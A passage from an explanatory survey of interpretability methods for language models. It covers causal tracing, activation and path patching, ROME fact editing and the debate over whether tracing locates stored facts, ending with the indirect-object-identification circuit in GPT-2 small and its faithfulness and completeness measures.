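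They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks instead of whole hidden states. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring single blocks generally had negligible effects. They therefore don't isolate the effect of any single MLP layer.

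The maps looked similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Some facts did not follow the average pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name, and for the location of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi".

### Freezing the MLP blocks

A restored hidden state affects the output through every later block, so its indirect effect does not show which blocks matter. To isolate the role of the MLP blocks, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that token as before, but held the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. The clean state could still influence the answer through attention.

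Suppose, again with invented numbers, that restoring layer 5 normally raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.10 to 0.35, but only to 0.12 with the MLP outputs frozen. Restoring layer 25 raises it to 0.30 normally and to 0.28 with the MLP outputs frozen. The state at layer 5 then depends on later MLP blocks for nearly all its effect, while the state at layer 25 already contains most of what those blocks contribute.

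Freezing the MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL removed the effect of states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect of states in higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs produced no similar transition between layers.

Meng and colleagues hypothesised from these results that, during factual recall, the middle MLP blocks receive a representation of the subject at its last token and add properties that the model has memorised about it. In their account, these additions accumulate over several layers, and attention in higher layers then copies the information to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, and tested this by editing one layer's weights with a method called ROME. That test started a dispute about what causal tracing shows about where facts are stored.

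The freezing test is good evidence that the MLP blocks do something essential between the early and middle layers, but not that they look up facts. They might, for example, combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one landmark, which later attention heads would need to retrieve the city. The frozen outputs may also disrupt the computation themselves, because the model computed them from noised input and they can conflict with the restored state.

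### Restoring and corrupting

Restoring a clean hidden state in a corrupted run roughly tests whether that state is sufficient for the clean run's output, and inserting a corrupted state into a clean run roughly tests whether the clean state it replaces is necessary.

As with swaps and ablations, neither result is conclusive, because the rest of the model keeps running. When Meng and colleagues restored a state, the words "is in downtown" were intact, so the state only had to supply what the noise had removed.

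Heimersheim and Nanda compare restoring and corrupting activations in an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize". Restoring only the head or only the embedding of "Peace" does not, because the neuron needs both. Corrupting the head, the embedding or the neuron is enough to stop the circuit from producing "Prize".

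Restoration therefore finds a cross-section of a circuit, a set of states that together contain the necessary information at one stage. It can miss the components that produced those states. In GPT-2 XL, for example, a clean state at layer 15 already includes the contributions of the 15 or so layers before it. The freezing test comes closer to testing necessity because it prevents the MLP blocks from responding to the clean state. Researchers use path patching, a more specific method, to find which components pass information directly to which others.

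The map also depends on how the two inputs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the states that distinguish the two landmarks. Patching from an Italian translation finds states that encode the language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" finds states that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls. Components that behave the same on both prompts do not appear on the map, even if the model could not answer without them.

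### Noise or another subject

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues did, with replacing it, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was not prominent when the subject was replaced. Across different numbers of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

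In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing tokens produced sharper peaks than adding noise, so noise does not always exaggerate localisation. Zhang and Nanda therefore do not call the original results illusory, though they suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified attention heads, called name movers, that copy the name they attend to. On normal prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended to "John" instead, which was now the correct completion. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).

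Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers. This brought the model's preference for "Mary" back to 1.04 after a replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. The heads therefore looked sufficient only in the replacement experiment, probably because the noise had also disrupted something that restoring them could not repair. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a related finding that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

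### How the metric changes the map

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer. An alternative is the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLP blocks at the subject's last token and divided the result by the corresponding sum for the subject's middle tokens.

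| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Restoring hidden states at the subject's last token has by far the largest effect when the effect is measured by probability. When it is measured by logit difference, the last token has only a slightly larger effect than other tokens if the prompt was corrupted by replacement, and a smaller effect than the middle tokens if it was corrupted with noise. The claim that recall happens specifically at the subject's last token is therefore less certain than the original maps suggest.

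Measuring effects in probability exaggerates some contributions because probability depends exponentially on the logits. If a component adds 2 to the correct answer's logit and nothing else changes, a probability of 0.001 rises to about 0.007, while a probability of 0.3 rises to 0.76. The second increase is more than 70 times as large as the first, although the component's contribution to the logit is the same.

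Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. In the task with John and Mary, replacing a name in the prompt left "Mary" with an average probability of only 0.03, so no restoration could lower it by more than 0.03. Restoring one head known to reduce the correct answer's score lowered this probability by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads, but the head did stand out when effects were measured by logit difference.

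Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens and measuring the logit difference where possible. Heimersheim and Nanda also favour the logit difference but warn that it can give false positives. The corrupted model often scores the wrong answer much higher than the right one, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong answer's score and look like a partial recovery. They advise checking each answer's score separately.

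If a model answers few factual prompts correctly, the researcher may have to compare entire output distributions. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studied a model with several parallel residual streams, and only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed its knowledge check. It therefore measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and patched distributions. This metric doesn't require a correct answer, but it also includes changes unrelated to the fact.

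When several layers are restored at once, the map shows their joint effect, which can exceed the sum of their individual effects. Under Meng and colleagues' settings, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak from joint restoration was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the peak from adding up single-layer effects. When the MLP layers were restored one at a time, they showed only a weak peak around layer 15. The difference may arise because several layers perform one step together, or because restoring them all stops corrupted information from re-entering between them.

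### Tracing individual experts

Tracing components smaller than an MLP block is sometimes useful. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of restoring a whole block comes from one expert.

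They added noise to the subject and measured the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test that choice. To restore a single expert, they subtracted its contribution in the corrupted run from its contribution in the clean run and added the difference to the block's output.

| Model | Experts used per token | Effect of restoring the block | Effect of restoring the chosen expert | Chosen expert minus average of other active experts |
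|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.901 | 0.463 | 0.400 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.457 | 0.099 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the block's effect. Inserting that expert's contribution from a different fact had an effect of −0.032, so the expert's effect was not just a general boost to factual answers. But restoring this expert never made the correct answer the model's top prediction. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active experts, while the pair selected by the router outperformed random pairs by 0.303. Successfully restoring a block can therefore depend on one expert or on a combination of experts.

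Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their results do not show whether experts at the subject's last token recall the fact, which Meng and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest.

### Diffusion language models

In GPT-2, the subject's last token is the first position where the model has access to the whole name, which could explain why restoration works so well there. Masked diffusion models provide a way to test this explanation. They generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, and every position receives information from both sides.

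*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of similar size, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In all four, restoring early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect. The LLaDA result is more informative because LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and may have inherited the pattern. Setting the MLP outputs to zero at this token, which is closer to a test of necessity, also did the most damage in the early and middle layers.

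The peaks were lower in the diffusion models. Park and Jo measured what share of the lost probability a restoration recovered, and compared facts for which the paired models were about equally confident. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama 3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen2.5's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

Part of the gap could come from the noise, which may disrupt the two kinds of model differently. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by corrupting the subject with the mask token, which diffusion models encounter throughout training. It also locates factual lookup in LLaDA's early MLP blocks and finds that first-layer attention assembles the state those blocks read.

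### Several components at once

Vig and colleagues' neurons had far larger effects together than separately, but testing every combination is impossible in a model with thousands of components. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, turned the search into a gradual one. They gave each component a number m between 0 and 1 and set

new output = (1 − m) · ordinary output + m · output recorded on the altered prompt

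They then used gradient descent to find the values of m with the largest joint effect. Penalties pushed each m towards 0 or 1 and limited the number of components selected.

Three methods of selecting 40% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium were compared on a set of gender-bias sentences. Choosing the heads with the largest individual effects gave a joint effect of 0.205. Adding the most helpful head at each step gave 0.237 but took almost six hours. A gradient method reached 0.233 in under two minutes. It also outperformed selection by individual effects for MLP neurons, where interactions were stronger.

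The selected heads can have a large joint effect without working together in a normal run, because the search can leave out heads that oppose the bias and so create a mixture of activations that the model would never produce by itself. In Llama 3.2 1B, the effect rose from 0.477 with 30% of the heads to 2.449 with 40%. This jump could come from heads that cooperate or from an unnatural combination that disrupts the model. To tell which, researchers would have to test the selected heads on new sentences and measure whether predictions unrelated to gender stay the same.

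## Whether causal tracing shows where facts are stored

In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token. Restoring a hidden state there can bring back the answer "Seattle" to a prompt about the Space Needle, but hidden states exist only while the model processes a prompt, and what the model has learned is in its weights. Meng and colleagues therefore needed a second experiment to argue that these blocks store facts. If the weights of a middle MLP block link the Space Needle to Seattle, editing them to link it to Paris should make the model answer "Paris" instead. The model should also give the new answer when the prompt is reworded, and still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

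### An MLP block as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat the activations of an MLP block's neurons as a key k, which identifies the subject, and the block's output as a value v, which contains information about it. The second of the block's two matrices, W, turns the key into the value:

v = W k

One matrix can hold many such pairs, at least approximately. David Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, had the idea of inserting a new pair into a layer's weights while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible. They worked with convolutional layers and found the change by numerical optimisation. For an MLP block, Meng and colleagues derived an exact formula, which they call ROME (rank-one model editing):

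new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − W k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)

Here k and v are the new key and value, and v − W k is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The matrix C summarises the keys that the block usually receives. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

Suppose each key has two numbers, each value has one, and W = (2, 1). The key (1, 1) then gives the value 3, and the researcher wants 8. If other keys use the first coordinate more, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1) and Λ is 5 / 1.25, or 4. The formula adds (1, 4) to W, which becomes (3, 5) and gives the value 8. Most of the change falls on the second coordinate, where it disturbs other keys less. The key (4, −1), for example, still gives 7.

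Meng and colleagues got the key for the Space Needle by averaging the activations at the last token of its name over 50 short random prefixes. They then used gradient descent to find an output for the block that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the landmark's location but not what kind of thing it is.

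An edit's success on the prompt it was made for is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location, because the editing method searches for whatever output at that location produces the new answer. Results on other prompts are more informative.

### ROME's results

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset, which has 21,919 false statements to insert. They tested each edit on the original prompt, on paraphrases, and on similar subjects that share the original answer. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements. The first two columns show how often the new answer was more probable than the true one, and the last shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects.

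| Method | Original prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method in this comparison that generalised to paraphrases without changing many answers about similar subjects. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

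Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the causal traces peaked. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But both peaks come from averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, a fact that traces to layer 5 should be easier to edit at layer 5 than one that traces to layer 20.

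### Tracing effect against edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. Many of these facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, which is layers 4 to 9. For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured what share of the lost probability returned when they restored MLP outputs around a given layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer and calculated

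rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

where both probabilities are those of the false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.51, the rewrite score is 0.49 / 0.98, or 0.5. They repeated this at nine layers.

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to calculate how much of the variance in edit success can be predicted from the layer, the tracing effect, or both together.

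| Measure of edit success | Layer alone (%) | Tracing effect alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, original prompt | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| ROME, paraphrases | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| "Fact forcing" by fine-tuning five layers | 63.4 | 10.0 | 66.6 |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variance in edit success on the original prompt. A researcher who wants to edit a fact in GPT-J should therefore choose a layer that works well on average and ignore the trace for that fact.

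The 94.7% figure is high mostly because edits failed at the last layer. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing effects to predict. These high scores cannot explain all the results, however, because success on paraphrases varied much more for reasons other than the layer, and tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

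Hase and colleagues also tried four editing tasks that resemble causal tracing more closely. The closest, fact forcing, trains the model to give the *true* answer when noise has corrupted the subject. Even for fact forcing, tracing added at most 3.2 points. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. They were also similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which makes it less likely that tracing failed only because most facts are spread across many layers.

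### Why an edit can succeed elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the score of "Seattle", and a fourth adds nothing to any city. If an edit makes the fourth layer add 8 to "Paris", the model answers "Paris" by 8 to 6. The edit succeeds even though the fourth layer had no part in the original answer and the old information is still in the other three.

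An example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. They multiplied GPT-2 XL's intermediate hidden states by its output matrix to see which word ranked highest at each layer after "Elon Musk was born in". "South", the start of "South Africa", became the top word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. They conclude that the model does not process the inserted fact like one it learned in training. This is a single example, but it shows that an edit can produce the intended answer without reproducing the original computation.

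Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where the model's representations carry factual information while it processes a prompt. The best place to overwrite that information may be somewhere else, since an edit could change it before or after that point. This view preserves the tracing results, but if edits also succeed at layers where tracing finds little, a successful edit at the traced layer cannot confirm that the fact is stored there.

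Hase and colleagues' result may also depend on their tracing method. They corrupted the subject with noise and measured probabilities, and Zhang and Nanda found that both choices can change the tracing results considerably. Traces that replace the subject with another and measure logit differences might predict edit success better, but Hase and colleagues did not test this. Their results are therefore evidence against using their traces to choose which layer to edit, but not against every method of localisation.

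It is also unclear why so many layers can hold an edited fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, partly because of evidence that a transformer's layers can be swapped with little effect. Hase and colleagues, who leave the question open, instead cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which makes it more surprising that edits succeed in so many layers.

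### What an edited fact implies

Even at a good layer, an edit may change less than a whole fact. Niu and colleagues, who had argued that knowledge neurons hold associations between words, also tested ROME in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They argued that a model that has learned a new fact should also accept its reverse and recognise it when it is reworded with synonyms.

After one edit changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Across the datasets tested, ROME changed the answer to the original prompt at least 96% of the time, but its scores for reversals and synonyms were much lower.

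ROME's formula helps explain the toothache result. An edit changes a block's output for another key only as far as that key resembles the edited one, after adjustment by C. In the two-number example, the key (4, −1) kept its old value exactly. If "tooth pain" produces a sufficiently different key from "toothache", the edit will not change the block's output for "tooth pain".

Niu and colleagues conclude that ROME alters patterns of word association rather than knowledge. Their results on reversed sentences are weaker evidence for this than their results on synonyms. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME works in only one direction, and they believe that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reversed sentence. If so, an edit could fully replace the fact in one direction and leave the other intact.

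One of the synonym tests may also be too strict. For example, Niu and colleagues used ROME to change the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, then checked whether the model would call him a linguist. But ROME penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Anaxagoras is a", which discourages that answer. The failure shows a limit of ROME, but it does not establish that the model stores nothing that deserves to be called a fact.

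Niu and colleagues also found that many causal traces of individual facts lack the two separate sites that appear in the average map, one at the subject in the middle layers and one at the end of the prompt. The average map therefore does not describe how the model recalls every fact.

### Recall in several steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves during recall instead of looking for one storage site. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Their account has three steps:

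1. Early MLP blocks add many associations to the hidden state at the subject's last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in higher layers use this information to extract the right answer from the subject's hidden state.

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues multiplied the subject's hidden state at each layer by the output matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They counted how many of the 50 were among the less common words in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP blocks to zero at the same position lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%.

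For the other two steps, they blocked the last token from attending to certain words in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, mainly in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. These results are evidence about where information moves, whereas causal tracing shows which states are enough to restore an answer.

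Geva and colleagues found that attention selects the answer from many candidates in the subject's hidden state, and doesn't only copy a recalled fact to the end of the prompt, as Meng and colleagues had proposed. In 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 XL, the correct answer was the top-scoring token in the output of at least one attention block at the last position. At that stage, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state.

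Attention heads may also store associations. Geva and colleagues found the link between subject and answer in the weights of a single head in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J. This analysis is approximate because it applies the weights to the subject's token embeddings, while the heads receive hidden states that earlier layers have changed. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a fact must be in the MLP weights.

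On this account, a ROME edit could work by adding a strong signal for "Paris" to the subject's hidden state. The model's attention heads would then extract that signal as usual, so the edit would not need to replace a stored fact. This would explain why edits at the subject's last token work well at so many layers.

### More than one path to an answer

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process the subject before the model can recall a fact about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each.

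For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which "Angela Merkel" needs no more processing. They did this by copying the subject's hidden state from one layer into all later layers and checking whether the model still answered "German". In their illustration, this works from layer 9.

They then looked for layers they could skip. They passed the subject's state directly from one chosen layer to another, and filled the layers in between with states from the prompt "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it did not need Merkel's states in the skipped layers. At each step, the search made the longest jump that preserved the answer. In the illustration, a jump from the embeddings to layer 5 failed, but a jump to layer 4 worked, and the search could then skip from layer 4 to layer 8.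 The result is a path, which is a set of layers sufficient to produce the answer.

Finally, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end as early as possible, to see whether later layers could do the same job.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average steps in the first path, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
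| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The second paths are strong evidence of redundancy. For about four-fifths of the facts, the model can prepare the subject for recall in at least two ways, and the search could easily have missed others. Hochman and colleagues could also combine the start of one path with the end of the other in about a third of cases.

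The evidence for gaps between the layers is mixed. Most paths in Qwen3 skip a layer, but about two-thirds of the first paths in Llama do not. Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may not use the second paths in ordinary runs. The depth of those paths depends partly on the method. When they stopped inserting states from the other prompt, Llama's second paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, though the number of steps changed little.

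They infer that the model stores each fact across several layers. The experiment supports only the claim that *recalling* a fact takes several layers. As they note, a layer on the path might supply part of the fact, or it might only put the subject into a form that another layer can use. The whole fact could therefore still be stored in a single layer.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that redundancy explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. An edit may work by changing any step the computation needs, even if that step does not supply the fact. This is plausible, but they did not edit any weights to test it.

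### Three paraphrases, three layers

If a trace finds where a fact is stored, different wordings of the fact should lead to the same place. Benz and colleagues traced three prompts in GPT-2 XL that the model completes with "Paris":

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

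Causal tracing peaked at layer 18 for one wording of a prompt about the Space Needle and at layer 14 for another. Benz and colleagues present these results as case studies from a tool for exploring models, not as a systematic test, and they note that the traces tended to fall in a similar region. Reporting only the peak layer can also exaggerate small differences. If restoring layers 12, 16 and 20 recovers 30%, 31% and 30% of the lost probability, the peak is at layer 16, but a change of two percentage points could move it to layer 12 or 20.

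The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its hidden states for these words, and what its weights contribute to them, are identical in the two clean runs. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from the words after the name or from the random noise in the trace, and neither can change where the model stores the fact.

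### Carried, stored or editable

Saying that a fact is "at layer 15" can mean that the hidden state at that layer carries information the model uses for its answer, that the layer's weights store the fact, or that changing those weights changes the answer.

The best-supported claim is that the hidden state at the subject's last token carries information the model needs. Causal tracing and Geva and colleagues' attention experiments both indicate this, using different interventions. The exact layer is much less certain, and the components responsible vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts in each of several models. Restoring early MLP blocks had large effects in GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, but in Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model the largest effects came from early attention blocks. The DeepSeek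 model is based on Qwen, so those two results are not independent.

Choe and colleagues' methods also gave conflicting results. Restoring the early attention outputs in the Qwen and DeepSeek models suggested that those outputs were important, and so did setting them to zero. But holding them at their corrupted values barely reduced the tracing effect. Even a claim about which kind of block supplies the information therefore needs more than one type of intervention.

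There is also good evidence that a model's factual answers can be edited, but ROME can change GPT-J's answer by editing almost any layer, not just the one that causal tracing identifies. The edited answer may not carry over when the prompt uses a synonym or reverses the fact.

The claim that facts are stored at the traced layer has the weakest support. A direct test would remove one fact from the weights there and check that the model loses it in every wording, that related facts survive, and that a similar change elsewhere affects the fact less. Hase and colleagues' fact-erasure experiment on 489 facts comes closest. They edited single layers or groups of five to make the true answer less probable. Knowing the tracing effect improved their predictions of edit success by at most 0.3 percentage points. But a layer can learn to suppress the answer "Seattle" without ever having stored the fact,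 so this experiment cannot show where the fact was before the edit.

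## Evidence from tracing a whole circuit

The experiments on factual recall mostly test one part of a model at a time, so even finding the exact layer that supplies "Seattle" would not explain how the steps from prompt to answer fit together. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to connect the main steps GPT-2 small takes in the name-completion task that Zhang and Nanda later used to compare patching methods. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

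Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high. One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that appears twice and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads does roughly this.

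### Path patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output and lets every later component respond. If the head influences the answer directly and also tells another head where to look, the result combines both routes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure one connection at a time, from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "Anna", "Tom" and "Paul", and store the output of every head in both runs.
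2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLP blocks respond, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, insert only the recorded input at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

If the logit difference falls sharply, the sender gives the receiver information that the model needs for this task. Wang and colleagues first used the final scores as the receiver and found the heads that affect the answer directly. They then treated those heads as receivers and worked back towards the input.

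### From the repeated name to the answer

| Heads | Number | Where they act | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Find "went", the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Turn later heads' attention away from "John" |
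| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Help to supply the name if the name movers fail |

The duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and where. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and pass this information to the name movers, which then attend mostly to "Mary".

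The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with other names or with the two names in swapped positions. The results roughly fit the formula

logit difference = 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

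To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

If this account is right, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With the same sentence about John, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone was not the cause. The result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the circuit because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary",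 which their analysis does not cover.

### What the 87% score measures

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the circuit could do the task alone. They kept each of the 26 heads only at the token where it plays its role and replaced all other head outputs with averages. If F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, then circuit faithfulness depends on

|F(M) − F(C)|

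The circuit's score was 0.46 below the original 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the original score. All the MLP blocks kept running during this test.

A simpler circuit, with about half as many heads and no negative or backup name movers, scored even better, with a gap of only 0.1. This may be partly because errors cancelled out. Without its two negative name movers, the 26-head circuit had a logit difference of 4.07, higher than the full model's. A circuit can therefore match the model's score by leaving out some heads that raise it and others that lower it.

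### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

Wang and colleagues use an imaginary model to explain a more serious problem. The model contains two separate circuits, A and B. Either can do the task, and an OR operation combines their results. Suppose a researcher has found only A. The table gives the scores of the full model and of A alone, where 1 means success.

| Disabled | Full model | Circuit A alone |
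|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Circuit A is perfectly faithful but only half the explanation. As with Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate, ablating one part at a time would make both circuits look unimportant.

Disabling A exposes the difference between the full model and the proposed explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete only if, for every set of heads K within it, the gap

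|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. They call this gap the incompleteness score. It is 1 in the example when K is the whole of A.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model, found other heads that now influenced the answer directly, and added the eight strongest not already in the circuit as backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the name movers even in the intact model, while others attend equally to both names or mostly to "John".

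These backup heads account for only part of the recovery. The two negative name movers also lowered the correct answer's score less than before, and one began to raise it. Wang and colleagues could not explain either change.

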